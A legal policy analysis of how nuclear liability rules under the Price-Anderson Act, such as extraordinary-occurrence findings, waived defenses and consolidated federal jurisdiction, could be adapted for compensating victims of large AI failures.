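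Under this design, no official can refuse to act or wait until a deadline has passed, so victims don't depend on the goodwill of an administration that may be promoting the industry. The history of the ENO rule also supports this design, because the rule's only use took 13 months and ended in a refusal.

Opponents of the nuclear industry made a similar argument in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld the cap on nuclear liability. Dobbins reports that they called the waiver of defenses "an idle gesture" because courts would probably hold nuclear companies strictly liable anyway. The Court disagreed because no such accident had ever come before a court, so nobody could know what standard the states would apply. The waiver spared victims the delay of finding out.

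The ARCH Act removes that uncertainty by imposing strict liability, but it leaves each claimant to prove the total harm the event caused. Suppose a model's errors allegedly killed 110 hospital patients and the developer disputes 15 of the deaths. The bill requires 100 deaths, so each family has to prove its own case and also show that at least five of the disputed deaths count. If one jury accepts six of them and another accepts three, the first family wins and the second loses, even though their own cases are equally good.

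Later families might be able to rely on the first verdict. In *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs to use a finding against a defendant from an earlier case in which they had taken no part. The developer could not use a verdict in its favor against later families, because they haven't had a chance to argue their own cases. The Court also warned that relying on one verdict could be unfair when others conflict with it, so contradictory results could leave every family to prove the total again. A class action would avoid this, but courts seldom allow one for deaths and injuries because the cause has to be proved person by person.

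A declaration settles the total once, so insurers can estimate what they will owe and start settling. Dobbins criticizes much of the Act but says the waiver would speed up payment after an ENO. That benefit may be limited, since insurers paid most Three Mile Island evacuees without waiting for any finding. An early declaration would mainly help people whose claims the insurers dispute, and only if it came well before their cases could reach trial.

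A drafter can combine the two approaches by making a declaration binding on every court while still letting claimants try to prove in court that an undeclared event met the definition. Developers would object that they could win before the authority and then have to win again in court hundreds of times. That objection is fair where the authority has investigated and explained its refusal, so courts could presume that such a refusal was correct unless a claimant brought strong evidence against it. A missed deadline should create no such presumption.

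### Barring court review

People can normally challenge a federal agency's final decision in court. As Dobbins explains, judges presume that Congress wants them to review agency decisions unless a statute clearly says otherwise. The ENO provision is clear enough to bar review. The only possible exception is for constitutional claims, which courts are even more reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred, but Dobbins doubts that the exception would apply to wording this broad.

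Dobbins criticizes more than the Price-Anderson Act's bar on review. The Act also caps damages, sets its own rules on where claims are heard, and makes an unenforceable promise of compensation from Congress. Courts have upheld these departures from ordinary procedure one at a time without asking whether they are acceptable together. Dobbins argues that procedure should be the same whatever a case is about, partly because interested parties can more easily distort rules made for one subject. He concedes that this principle is hard to apply to mass disasters.

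Speed is the usual justification for barring review. A developer facing billions of dollars in claims would appeal any finding against it, and victims would have to wait for the appeal to end. The NRC also cited speed when it declined to wait for the end of the Three Mile Island cleanup, but the bar on review did not shorten the 385 days before its decision. The bar also stopped the residents from asking a court whether the NRC had correctly interpreted "could have been" exposed, the phrase behind the dispute over a child downwind of the plant.

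A court could have answered that question without recalculating any doses. Judges are well placed to interpret a statute and decide whether an agency followed its own rules, but not to second-guess its measurements. Review limited to those legal and procedural questions would catch many serious errors without repeating the investigation.

An uncorrected refusal to declare an ENO may also take more from nuclear victims than Congress intended in 1966, when it expected them to keep their state-law rights. Since 1988, state law has applied to nuclear claims only where it is consistent with the Act's main liability section. Dobbins thinks a defendant could reasonably argue that, because this section waives defenses only after an ENO, a state's strict liability rule is inconsistent with it in any smaller accident. If a court agreed, victims denied an ENO would have to prove negligence even in a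 state that normally wouldn't require it, and no court could review the denial. An AI law should say that a refusal leaves state law as it was. The Future of Life Institute bill has such a clause, which preserves every other claim that state law allows.

Developers also have good reason to want review. Reactor owners accepted the waiver by contract, but if Congress imposed an AI rule directly by statute, a developer could lose its defenses because of a finding it never agreed to be bound by, perhaps without a hearing. A bar on all review would then be much more open to a constitutional challenge, which could delay payment for years.

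One short appeal would probably take less time than that challenge. The finding could stay in force during the appeal so claimants could gather evidence and prepare for trial, but nobody could collect a judgment that depended on it until the court had ruled. Victims and developers should both have the right to appeal, because an error or political pressure on the authority can hurt either.

### A federal backstop with the same kind of trigger

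A declaration could also determine whether public money is available. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, with layers modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, for AI losses too large for private insurers. It cites a July 2026 report by a group of insurance and AI specialists that sketches about $500 million of private coverage, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government paying only for losses above both. If the pool held $20 billion, private coverage would pay $500 million of a $30 billion disaster, the pool would pay $20 billion and taxpayers would pay $9.5 billion.

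CSIS wants Congress to do this in stages because nobody yet has the loss data to set the amounts. NIST would first build a database of AI incidents, and federal and state officials would identify which losses insurers now exclude. Congress could then decide whether to create a backstop and how large to make it.

The statute would define the trigger in advance, in three parts: a specified type of failure in a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products), a threshold for total losses, and an official with the power to certify the event. CSIS gives the Treasury secretary's role under TRIA as an example of the third. It cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as a warning about vague triggers. The attack led to a dispute of about $1.4 billion over whether insurers could refuse to pay the drug company Merck under an exclusion for acts of war. The parties settled in January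 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. CSIS fears that arguments over an unclear AI trigger could take up a backstop's first ten years.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is growing. CSIS replies that, if they are right, the backstop will never be used and will cost nothing. But a promise of federal money can make companies less careful even if the government never pays. The report CSIS relies on makes a related complaint, that TRIA has acted as a subsidy.

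The CSIS trigger would not replace a declared AI event. It determines who pays for a loss but not what victims have to prove, so a patient could still have to prove negligence even after the government had agreed to cover the developer's bill. It is also narrower, because a stolen model used in an attack may not have failed.

Congress could use a single finding both to declare an AI event and to start federal payments, which would prevent contradictory decisions about the same event. But every declaration would then commit federal money, and the government would have the same reason to refuse as the Energy Department has with its contractors. It would be safer for the board to declare the event and for the Treasury to decide separately, using the board's figures, whether losses have reached the level at which federal payments begin.

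### An illustrative timetable

In this timetable, an independent five-member board with the power to subpoena records decides whether to declare an AI event. No legislature or organization has proposed this board. Day 0 is the day the board learns of a possible event, whether from a company's report, a petition or the news.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as a company learns that its model may be involved | Developer and deployer stop deleting logs and test results, and save a copy of the exact version of the model |
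| 72 hours after that | They report to the board |
| Day 7 | The board publishes a notice and asks for evidence |
| Day 60 | The board publishes a provisional estimate of the harm, which has no legal effect |
| Day 90 | The board decides, or extends the time once and gives reasons |
| Day 150 | Last day for a decision after an extension |
| 30 days after the decision | Last day to appeal |
| 120 days after an appeal | A federal appeals court rules |

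Any outside person who has suffered harm could petition the board to declare an AI event, as could a state attorney general, the developer, the deployer or either company's insurer. To keep out minor complaints, the board would have to open a proceeding only if the petition offered credible evidence of harm reaching a tenth of any threshold in the harm test, such as 10 deaths or $100 million in losses. The board could also open a proceeding on its own initiative, as the NRC can.

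**Deadlines.** If the board uses its extension and someone appeals on the last possible day, the court rules by day 300, 85 days sooner than the NRC reached its decision on Three Mile Island. The Cyber Monitoring Centre took about two months to estimate losses, so a body with stronger powers could realistically do so by day 60. Finding out what the model did is harder than estimating losses, and the board could use the extension only for that question.

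If the board has not decided by the end of day 150, claimants could prove in court that the event met the definition, and the board's failure to decide would not count for or against them. State filing deadlines would pause from day 0 until the board decided or ran out of time. Otherwise, someone with one year to sue could lose 150 days of it waiting for an answer.

**Evidence.** The 72-hour limit comes from Illinois's deadline for developers to report critical safety incidents. Saving the exact version of the model matters because developers update models often, and a later version may not repeat the behavior. CSIS suggests that Congress could shield mandatory incident reports from discovery in lawsuits so that companies report more freely. That is reasonable for a company's own account of what went wrong, but if the shield also covered the underlying logs, claimants could lose the best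 evidence that the model caused their injuries. The statute should protect the report but let claimants see the logs under a court order that guards trade secrets.

The board could reopen a refusal to declare an event within six years, the same period the ARCH Act gives victims to sue, if new evidence might change the result. For example, if the board had counted 80 deaths and doctors later linked 25 more to the same flaw, the total of 105 would meet the threshold. The board could withdraw a declaration only if someone had obtained it by fraud, and victims who had already been paid honestly would keep the money.

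## Choosing which defenses are given up, and by whom

A declaration helps victims only if it has legal consequences. After an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO), defendants give up three kinds of defense, and Congress could apply the same waivers to a declared AI event. But the nuclear waivers suit the neighbors of a power plant, who have no contract with it and can do little to protect themselves. Victims of an AI disaster may have accepted a chatbot's terms of service or neglected their own computer security.

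### The three nuclear waivers

Section 2210(n)(1) of the U.S. Code authorizes the three waivers. The NRC's standard forms, which the eCFR reproduces, explain the first in more detail than the statute does.

That waiver covers the "conduct of the claimant or fault of persons indemnified". The forms give four examples: negligence, contributory negligence, assumption of risk, and unforeseeable intervening causes, including natural disasters and the acts of other people. The Act doesn't mention intervening causes, but because the forms do, an operator cannot argue after an ENO that a saboteur or an earthquake was the real cause of the accident. The indemnity agreement also covers the conduct of anyone through whom the claimant sues, so a widow's award is not reduced if her husband ignored a warning.

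The second waiver covers charitable and governmental immunity. Some states treat immunity as a limit on a court's power to hear a case, which the parties normally cannot waive, so the Act makes the waiver effective even in those states. It is the only waiver that can apply without an ENO. For Energy Department contractors who handle nuclear waste, the secretary can extend it to any nuclear incident.

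The third waiver covers filing deadlines. A defendant cannot rely on a state's deadline if the claimant sues within three years of when they first knew, or reasonably could have known, about both the injury and its cause. A claimant whose state allows more time keeps the extra time.

The waiver also had an outer time limit, counted from the accident. The U.S. Congress set it at ten years in 1966, raised it to twenty in *Public Law 94-197* (1975), and removed it in the *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988*. If an accident in June 2030 exposed a resident to radiation, she might develop cancer in June 2049 and learn in June 2051 that the accident probably caused it. The twenty-year limit would have expired a year before she learned this.

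| Version of the Act | Outer limit | Waiver protects her until |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 10 years | June 2040, nine years before her diagnosis |
| 1975 | 20 years | June 2050, a year before she learns the cause |
| 1988 | None | June 2054 |

Some of the NRC's printed forms are out of date. In July 2026 one insurance form still had the ten-year limit and another the twenty-year limit, although the indemnity agreements had neither. Insurers may use newer wording in the policies they sell. If they don't, a defendant could argue that the old limit still applies, because the waivers do not apply to claims outside the policy's coverage. The resident would answer that Congress abolished the limit, but she might have to litigate the point. An AI law should put the deadline in the statute and require every policy to match it.

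### What defendants can still argue

Besides disputing causation and the amount of the harm, defendants can still argue that:

- the claimant failed to take reasonable steps to limit the loss
- the claimant deliberately suffered the injury, or deliberately and wrongfully caused the accident
- the claimant works at the site, in the activity that led to the accident, and workers' compensation covers the injury
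- the claim is for punitive damages
- the claim exceeds the liability cap or falls outside the coverage, for example because an act of war caused the accident

The second argument is close to the one Kerr-McGee made about Karen Silkwood, so a waiver would not have stopped the company from making it. The third has an exception for people building a new reactor beside an operating one, who can use the waivers even though they work at the same site. Under the fourth, a claimant can still seek punitive damages but has to prove that part of the case under ordinary state law. Since 1988, courts have been unable to award punitive damages against anyone whose liability the government must pay, which mainly protects the Energy Department's contractors.

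One claim can involve most of these rules. Suppose a city owns a reactor, and a contractor's employee secretly disables the alarm on a filter. Radioactive iodine escapes. A teacher who lives nearby keeps eating vegetables from her garden after officials warn residents not to. Eight years later she develops thyroid cancer. Her losses total $400,000, including $60,000 that resulted from putting off surgery against her doctor's advice. She learns of the link to the accident a year after her diagnosis and sues two years after that. Her state allows two years from diagnosis to sue.

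| Issue | Without an ENO finding | With an ENO finding |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | She has to prove it | She doesn't have to prove it |
| Sabotage | The city can blame the employee | The city cannot use this defense |
| Garden vegetables | A jury could put her 25 percent at fault | No reduction |
| Immunity | The city may be immune | The city cannot claim immunity |
| Deadline | She sued a year too late | She sued in time |
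| Delayed surgery | She loses $60,000 | She loses $60,000 |
| Causation | She has to prove it | She has to prove it |
| Award if she proves causation | Nothing | $340,000 |

Even in a state with a longer deadline and no immunity, she would receive only $255,000 without a finding, and she would first have to prove carelessness. Most courts would judge carelessness by federal dose limits, according to testimony to the U.S. Senate.

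The city might also cite the vegetables as a failure to limit the loss, because that defense is not waived. Courts traditionally apply it only to what a person does after the injury. When exposure is slow, it is hard to say when the injury happened, so an AI law should define how to separate conduct before the injury from conduct after it.

### How the waivers bind companies that never signed

A reactor's operator signs the indemnity agreement on behalf of itself and every other person indemnified, and the insurance form has a similar clause. A company that made a faulty pump therefore loses its defenses without signing anything. In return, the operator's insurance and the industry fund pay what the company owes, up to the cap, but the company cannot refuse the waiver and keep this coverage.

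Congress chose waivers over a federal strict liability statute because it thought they would interfere less with state law, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1978.

Frontier developers do not need a federal license to train or release a model and have no indemnity agreement with the government, so Congress would need another way to bind them. It has three main options.

Congress could require companies to buy insurance containing the waivers before releasing a frontier model. This would provide money for claims as well as waive defenses, but it would depend on insurers, many of whom are now excluding AI losses. If Congress copied the nuclear wording, the waivers would apply only up to the coverage limit. With a $500 million policy and $3 billion of harm, ordinary law would govern the remaining $2.5 billion.

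The government could require the waivers from any developer that wants a federal contract or a place in a federal backstop. Developers that agreed to the terms would find it hard to challenge them. But a developer could decline, and its victims would then gain nothing from a declaration. The companies most likely to decline might be those that worry least about accidents.

Congress or a state could make developers strictly liable by statute after a declaration. The statute would bind every developer, whatever it has signed, and liability wouldn't be capped at the amount of an insurance policy. But it would provide no money, so victims might win a judgment that a bankrupt company, or a foreign one with no American assets, never pays.

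The best combination is a statute that removes the defenses and an insurance requirement that provides the money. Congress's reason for avoiding a statute in 1966 was not especially strong even then, because a waiver changes the outcome of the same state-law claims that a statute would.

### The defenses in an AI lawsuit

| Defense | Do the nuclear waivers cover it? |
|---|---|
| The developer was careful | Yes |
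| Somebody else misused the model | Yes, except in an act of war |
| The claimant was careless | Yes |
| The claimant agreed to arbitration or limits on liability | Mostly not |
| The claimant lost only money | Probably not |
| Section 230 protects the developer | No |

**Misuse by others.** A developer whose model helped a criminal would argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts sometimes reject that argument even without a waiver. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held the site's owners strictly liable, partly because such a crime was not extraordinary. A stolen AI model raises much the same question, but other states could answer it differently, so a statute should settle it.

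The exception for war needs more careful drafting than it did in 1966, because governments carry out many serious cyberattacks without declaring war. If the AI rule excluded any "act of war", developers and victims could end up disputing whether an attack counted as war, as insurers and policyholders did after the NotPetya cyberattack. The exception could instead apply only to a war that Congress has declared.

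A developer could also argue that the AI model was the intervening cause because it acted on its own. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the ARCH Act, rules out any defense that the AI acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

The nuclear waiver of defenses based on the claimant's carelessness makes sense because neighbors can do little to make a reactor safer, but a company can do a great deal to secure its own computers. Suppose an AI agent steals $50 million from a bank that had ignored a critical software update for a year. Under the nuclear rule, the developer would have to pay the full amount, which would give the bank less reason to install updates. The law could keep the full waiver for individuals but reduce the award to an organization that was grossly careless about its own security. The ARCH Act doesn't address claimants' carelessness, so each state's ordinary rules would presumably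 apply.

People who live near a reactor have no contract with its operator, so the nuclear forms don't address arbitration. Many chatbot users have accepted terms of service that send disputes to a private arbitrator and limit what the developer owes, sometimes to as little as $100. A claimant could argue that the limit is an assumption of risk, a defense waived under the nuclear forms. That argument doesn't work for an arbitration clause, which determines only where the dispute is heard.

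The ARCH Act overrides both, but it is a model bill for state legislatures, and the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally prevents states from exempting a type of claim from arbitration. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected a West Virginia rule that kept families' negligence claims against nursing homes out of arbitration. Congress can create exemptions, as it did in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and harassment, and it could include one in a federal AI law.

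Under the economic loss rule, a person who suffers no injury or property damage usually cannot sue for negligence over purely financial losses such as lost income. A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 and 2016 forced thousands of residents out of their homes, and in 2019 the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover the resulting lost income. After Three Mile Island, a federal appeals court let Pennsylvania and several local governments pursue claims for their response costs because they alleged that radioactive material had entered public buildings. An AI failure might leave no physical trace on which to base a similar claim.

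The waiver of fault probably doesn't remove this rule, because the rule concerns the kind of loss. Under the draft definition of an AI event, stolen money and the cost of official precautions count toward the $1 billion threshold, so they could lead to a declaration even though the people who lost the money might be unable to recover it.

Abolishing the rule completely would go too far, because after a blackout every shop, its suppliers and their suppliers could sue. A reasonable limit would allow claims for the kinds of loss that count toward the threshold, but not for the lost profits of businesses that the event affected only through their customers or suppliers.

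**Section 230.** Under this 1996 federal law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which protects a social network from most lawsuits over its users' posts. The law probably doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits over text or code that its own model wrote, but a developer could argue that the model only rearranged other people's material. The only immunities the nuclear waivers cover are charitable and governmental, so copying those waivers wouldn't affect Section 230. Because Section 230 overrides conflicting state law, Congress would have to exclude declared AI events from it.

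### Who should lose the defenses

After an ENO, everyone who might be liable loses the defenses. That is fair to suppliers because one set of funds pays for all of them. Without shared funds, the same rule could make a rural hospital pay for deaths it could not have prevented, caused by a model it couldn't inspect.

The ARCH Act instead imposes strict liability only on frontier developers in the model's "chain of development". These can include the company that trained the original model, another frontier developer that modified it, and one that released its weights. Independent customers, cloud providers, resellers and universities are exempt from the bill, but other laws still apply to them.

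Each developer in the chain owes victims the full amount of their damages. Suppose a model causes $2 billion of harm and a court finds its original developer 70 percent responsible and a second developer 30 percent. Victims can collect all $2 billion from the first company, which can then recover $600 million from the second. If the second company is bankrupt, the first company bears the loss, not the victims.

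The bill is less clear about published models. A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" harm within five years of release, but the general rule in the same section has neither limit. A developer would argue that the specific clause controls. If that argument succeeded, a company that gave its model to everyone could have a defense that a company whose model was stolen would lack. Keeping the five-year limit and deleting "reasonably foreseeable" would fix this.

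Another problem is that a small company could strip the safeguards from a published model and sell the result to criminals. The bill would not cover that company because it has never trained a frontier model, so the original developer would have to pay. A drafter could let the developer recover part of the cost from any company whose carelessness contributed to the harm, including a customer. Victims would have a simple claim against one company, and the companies could argue about fault among themselves afterward.

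### Causation after a declaration

Causation would be the hardest issue left, and radiation shows why removing the need to prove fault may not be enough. Suppose an accident exposes 10,000 people, 100 of whom would have developed a certain cancer anyway, and causes 40 more cases. Doctors usually can't tell which cases the accident caused. Each of the 140 patients can show only a 29 percent chance that the accident was responsible, and a court requires more than 50 percent, so all 140 lose.

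If the accident had caused 120 extra cases, each patient could show a 55 percent chance that it caused their illness. All 220 would then win, including the 100 who would have become ill anyway. An ENO finding would not change either result.

A similar problem arises when an AI model helps someone do something they might have managed alone. Suppose an attacker had a 10 percent chance of making a dangerous virus without help and a 15 percent chance with a model's help. If the attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is 5 in 15, or 33 percent. Thousands of people could be ill, and all of them would lose their cases. Legislators can avoid this by asking whether the model "materially" contributed to the attack instead of whether the attack would have failed without it. The state AI safety laws already use that word.

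Other AI harms will be simpler. Bank records can show where stolen money went, and a hospital knows when its power failed.

An AI board's declaration could settle more than an ENO finding does. The NRC decides whether the release and the damage were substantial, but not which illnesses the accident caused. The board could publish a list of the harms it found the event had caused, with dates and places. Courts could then presume that the event caused a claimant's loss if the loss matched the list, and the developer could try to prove otherwise.

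The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member countries must write into national law by December 9, 2026, contains a similar presumption. A court must presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut the presumption. Courts can also order defendants to disclose evidence.

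Records matter because the defendant usually holds them. The Senate testimony said Congress might consider who should have the burden of proving causation in a nuclear case when records are inadequate. For AI, the law could put that burden on any company that deleted logs it had a duty to keep. Otherwise, a developer might be better off with no logs than with damaging ones. Keeping logs for a long time puts privacy at risk, though, because they may contain millions of people's conversations. Requiring companies to keep ordinary logs for a shorter period, but to save everything once an event begins, would limit that risk.

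Under the original scheme of the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, as set out in the U.S. Code, a person who had lived for at least two years in certain counties downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests, and later developed a listed disease, could receive $50,000 without showing that fallout had caused it. Congress revived the program with larger payments in 2025. Fixed payments are quick, but many cancers cost far more than $50,000.

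Courts could also award damages in proportion to the probability that the accident caused each cancer. If each of the 140 cancer patients had lost $400,000, each would receive 40/140 of that, about $114,000. The total would be $16 million, the cost of the 40 cancers that the accident caused. Those 40 patients would receive too little and the other 100 too much, but the defendant would pay for the harm it had done. This approach works best for illnesses with good statistics, and an AI event may be the first of its kind, with no statistics available.

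### Waivers in exchange for a cap

Nuclear companies waive defenses as part of a bargain that also caps what they owe. The Supreme Court examined that bargain in *Duke Power* (1978). Two organizations and 40 people who lived near two planned plants in North and South Carolina had challenged the cap, then $560 million. The trial judge ruled that the cap was unconstitutional, partly because victims received nothing in return for giving up full compensation.

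The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which a court should uphold unless Congress has acted irrationally. Industry witnesses had told Congress that they would leave the field if their liability were not capped. The Court accepted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but thought an accident with damage above the cap was extremely unlikely and noted that Congress had promised to act if one happened. It also doubted that the cap would make companies careless, since they still had to satisfy the licensing rules and an accident could bankrupt the utility.

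The Court didn't decide whether the Constitution requires Congress to give victims something in return. It found that the assured fund, Congress's promise and the waiver of defenses together gave them a reasonable substitute anyway. A lawsuit with no cap might have been worth less, because the companies could have run out of money.

One weakness in this reasoning is that the cap applies to every nuclear incident, while the waivers apply only after an ENO finding. An accident that caused more than $560 million of damage would easily pass the $5 million damage test, but it would also have to pass the release test, and the NRC would have to make a finding in time. Residents could in principle have their compensation capped and still have to prove negligence. An AI law should apply the cap only where the defenses have also been waived.

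The argument for a liability cap is weaker for AI. Frontier developers have built their industry without one, so they would struggle to claim that they need one to get started. They also have no licensing system as strict as the NRC's to keep them careful once a cap has reduced what they stand to lose. The better argument is that insurers find it easier to cover a fixed amount, and an assured $20 billion may be worth more to victims than an unlimited claim against a company that can pay $5 billion.

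Trout's proposal accepts the bargain and would also make the developer's liability exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. The developer's customers would not need to buy insurance against the same disaster, but a customer that had used the model recklessly would owe the victims nothing. The Future of Life Institute's bill takes almost the opposite approach.

| | Price-Anderson after an ENO | Trout | Future of Life Institute |
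|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of fault | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Who can be liable | Anyone responsible | Developer only | Frontier developers, plus others under existing law |
| Cap on compensation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes | No |

The ARCH Act caps only the civil penalties that a state attorney general can seek, at $5 million per violation, and that cap doesn't apply to disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would have an unlimited right to compensation but no assurance that the developer could pay.

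The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 suggests a compromise. It makes the company responsible for a spill strictly liable up to a cap, but removes the cap if the company was grossly negligent or broke certain federal safety rules. A similar rule for AI would let most victims collect from a fund without proving fault, while those with evidence of serious wrongdoing could seek the rest of their losses from the developer. It would also restore some of the deterrence that a cap removes.

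### An illustrative set of waivers

These clauses continue the illustrative AI rule, and no legislature or organization has proposed them. They would apply to claims by outside persons after a declaration:

1. Any frontier developer that trained, modified or published the model is liable for the harm that the event caused, without proof of fault. For a published model, this covers harm within five years of its release.
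2. It is no defense that the model acted autonomously or that a third party or a natural event intervened. The only exception is an attack by a country on which Congress has declared war.
3. The claimant's carelessness does not reduce an award, unless the claimant is an organization that was grossly careless about its own security. A failure to limit the loss after the event still counts.
4. Arbitration clauses, limits on liability in terms of service, and Section 230 do not apply.
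5. Claimants can recover for death, injury and any kind of loss that counts toward the harm test.
6. Claimants have three years to sue from the declaration, or from when they could first have known of both the injury and its cause, whichever is later.
7. Courts presume that the event caused any harm that matches the board's published list. They also presume causation against a company that failed to keep required records. The company can rebut either presumption.
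8. Frontier developers must insure themselves and contribute to a shared fund. Liability under these clauses stops at $20 billion per event, but only if that much money is available and the claimant has not proved gross negligence.
9. Other companies remain liable under ordinary law, and the developer can recover from them in proportion to their fault.

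## Bringing the claims into one federal court

From 1966 to 1988, the Price-Anderson Act opened the federal courts only to claims from an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO), and older descriptions of the Act reflect that rule. Congress then changed it, and a claim from any nuclear incident, even a small leak, can now go to federal court. An ENO finding still triggers the waivers, which change what a claimant has to prove, but it no longer affects where claims are heard.

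### Twelve years of argument over Three Mile Island

Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of cases, mainly claims that arise under federal law and claims between citizens of different states. A Pennsylvania resident's negligence suit against a Pennsylvania utility over the Three Mile Island accident was neither. The 1966 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act also let federal courts hear claims arising from an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO), but the NRC decided in 1980 that the accident was not one.

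About 2,000 people who had lived near the plant sued over illness or fear of radiation, and 72 tourism businesses sued over lost trade. They filed in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Mississippi. The Third Circuit's *In re TMI Litigation Cases Consolidated II* (1991) compares the path of these suits to a pendulum.

| Year | Decision | Where the suits belonged |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | The federal judge in Harrisburg accepts suits that allege an ENO | Federal court |
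| 1984 | *Stibitz*: no federal jurisdiction over a suit filed after the NRC's finding | State court |
| 1986 | *Kiick*: none over earlier suits either | State court |
| 1988 | Congress opens federal courts to claims from any nuclear incident | Federal court |
| 1990 | The Harrisburg court holds the 1988 change unconstitutional | State court, pending appeal |
| 1991 | The Third Circuit upholds the change | Federal court |

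The appeal in *Kiick* was about punitive damages, but the judges themselves raised the question of federal jurisdiction. Judge Seitz wrote that a federal court had jurisdiction under the Act "if, and only if" the NRC had found an ENO. A plausible allegation of an ENO was not enough, partly because judges were poorly equipped to assess the technical criteria.

The Harrisburg judge had warned that this reading would create a "legal hiatus", a period after an accident when nobody knew which court should act. Seitz thought the worry exaggerated. He argued that victims could start in state court, and that their cases would not have gone far before the NRC ruled, because nobody could know which defenses were available. If so, the cases would be stuck until the ruling. He also expected the NRC's planned new criteria to shorten the wait, but the NRC dropped them in 2000.

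The lack of an ENO finding hurt the *Kiick* plaintiffs less than it might have, because the defendants had agreed that, for compensatory damages, the court could assume they were liable and try causation first. Fault would matter only to punitive damages.

In 1988 the U.S. Congress replaced "an extraordinary nuclear occurrence" with "a nuclear incident" in the jurisdiction clause and applied the change to pending suits. The defendants moved the cases to federal court, and the residents objected that Congress had no power to send them there. The Harrisburg judge agreed. State law would still decide the claims, so in the judge's view Congress had given federal courts jurisdiction without giving them any federal law to apply.

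The Third Circuit disagreed because the Act does more than choose a court. It caps liability, limits punitive damages and can remove defenses, so federal law shapes the claim even if state law supplies most of its content. Judge Anthony Scirica agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. He thought these were still state-law claims, some of which might raise no federal issue. In his view, federal courts could hear them because federal issues were likely and Congress had good reason to want large nuclear cases handled in an orderly way.

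That ruling came more than twelve years after the accident, and no court had yet decided whether radiation had made any of the 2,000 plaintiffs ill. In 1996 the Harrisburg court found that ten test plaintiffs had too little evidence of their doses and dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims. In 1999 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against those ten but reversed it for the others, who had not agreed to be bound by the test cases.

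### How the current rule works

The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* gives jurisdiction to the federal court for the district where a nuclear incident takes place, regardless of the parties' home states or the amount of money at stake. For covered incidents abroad, jurisdiction goes to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Claimants can still file in state court, and a case stays there if nobody objects. But if a defendant, the NRC or the secretary of energy asks, a case in state court or the wrong federal court must move to the designated federal court. Claimants have no right to require this, even to bring scattered cases together.

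The chief judge can appoint a panel of federal judges to manage the cases from an accident after a finding that claims will probably exceed the plant's own insurance or that the cases will place an unusual burden on the court. The panel can combine similar claims, decide which kinds go first, assign them to judges and write special procedural rules. It also sends the president any data that would help estimate the total damages.

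A single court is also needed to control spending from a limited fund. Once the court finds that claims may exceed the liability cap, insurers and other payers need its approval to pay out more than 15 percent of the cap. That threshold is about $2.4 billion for a large reactor. The court then approves a plan that divides the money among injuries, property damage and illnesses that may not have appeared yet. Otherwise, early property damage claims could use up money needed by people who develop cancer later.

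### Whose law the federal court applies

The federal court applies the law of the state where the incident happened, unless that law is inconsistent with the Act's main liability section. In 1996 this rule ended some of the Three Mile Island cases. Residents had sued in Mississippi, which allowed more time than Pennsylvania, but the Third Circuit held that Pennsylvania's two-year deadline applied. An ENO finding could have saved some of those cases by triggering the waiver of filing deadlines.

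Courts disagree about how much state law the word "inconsistent" removes. In *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison* (1994), a worker sued over radiation received at an Illinois nuclear plant. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, held that federal dose limits were the whole standard of care, and the claim failed because the worker's dose was within them. The Third Circuit took the same approach to the Three Mile Island claims in 1995.

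Suppose an operator ignores an alarm and a neighbor receives 0.08 rem. Under the *O'Conner* approach, the neighbor cannot show a breach because the dose is below the annual public limit of 0.1 rem. A jury applying ordinary negligence law could consider the ignored alarm, although the neighbor would struggle to prove that such a small dose caused an illness.

By 2024 five federal appeals courts had adopted the federal standard, according to the law firm advisory *Eighth Circuit Creates Circuit Split Under Price-Anderson Act* (Arnold & Porter, 2024). The Eighth Circuit then refused to follow them in a case brought by two sisters who had lived for years in apartments near St. Louis that flooded from Coldwater Creek. The sisters say waste from uranium processing that began during World War II contaminated the creek. Doctors diagnosed both with the same blood cancer in 2018.

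Judge Arnold (2024), in *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation*, held that the sisters who sued could rely on Missouri's standards of care. The Price-Anderson Act displaces only state law that conflicts with its liability section, and that section doesn't mention dose limits. The NRC said in 1986 that following its rules is evidence of reasonable care but does not rule out negligence.

The companies asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) agreed with them on the law but advised the Court to wait. No appeals court had considered some of their arguments, and nobody yet knew whether Missouri's standard differed from the federal one enough to change the result. It was also unclear which standard should apply to a defendant without a federal license, such as the airport authority that owned one of the sites. Nuclear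 News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (2026) reports that the Court refused the case on May 18, 2026, without giving reasons. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split in Place* (2026) explains that the refusal leaves the disagreement in place.

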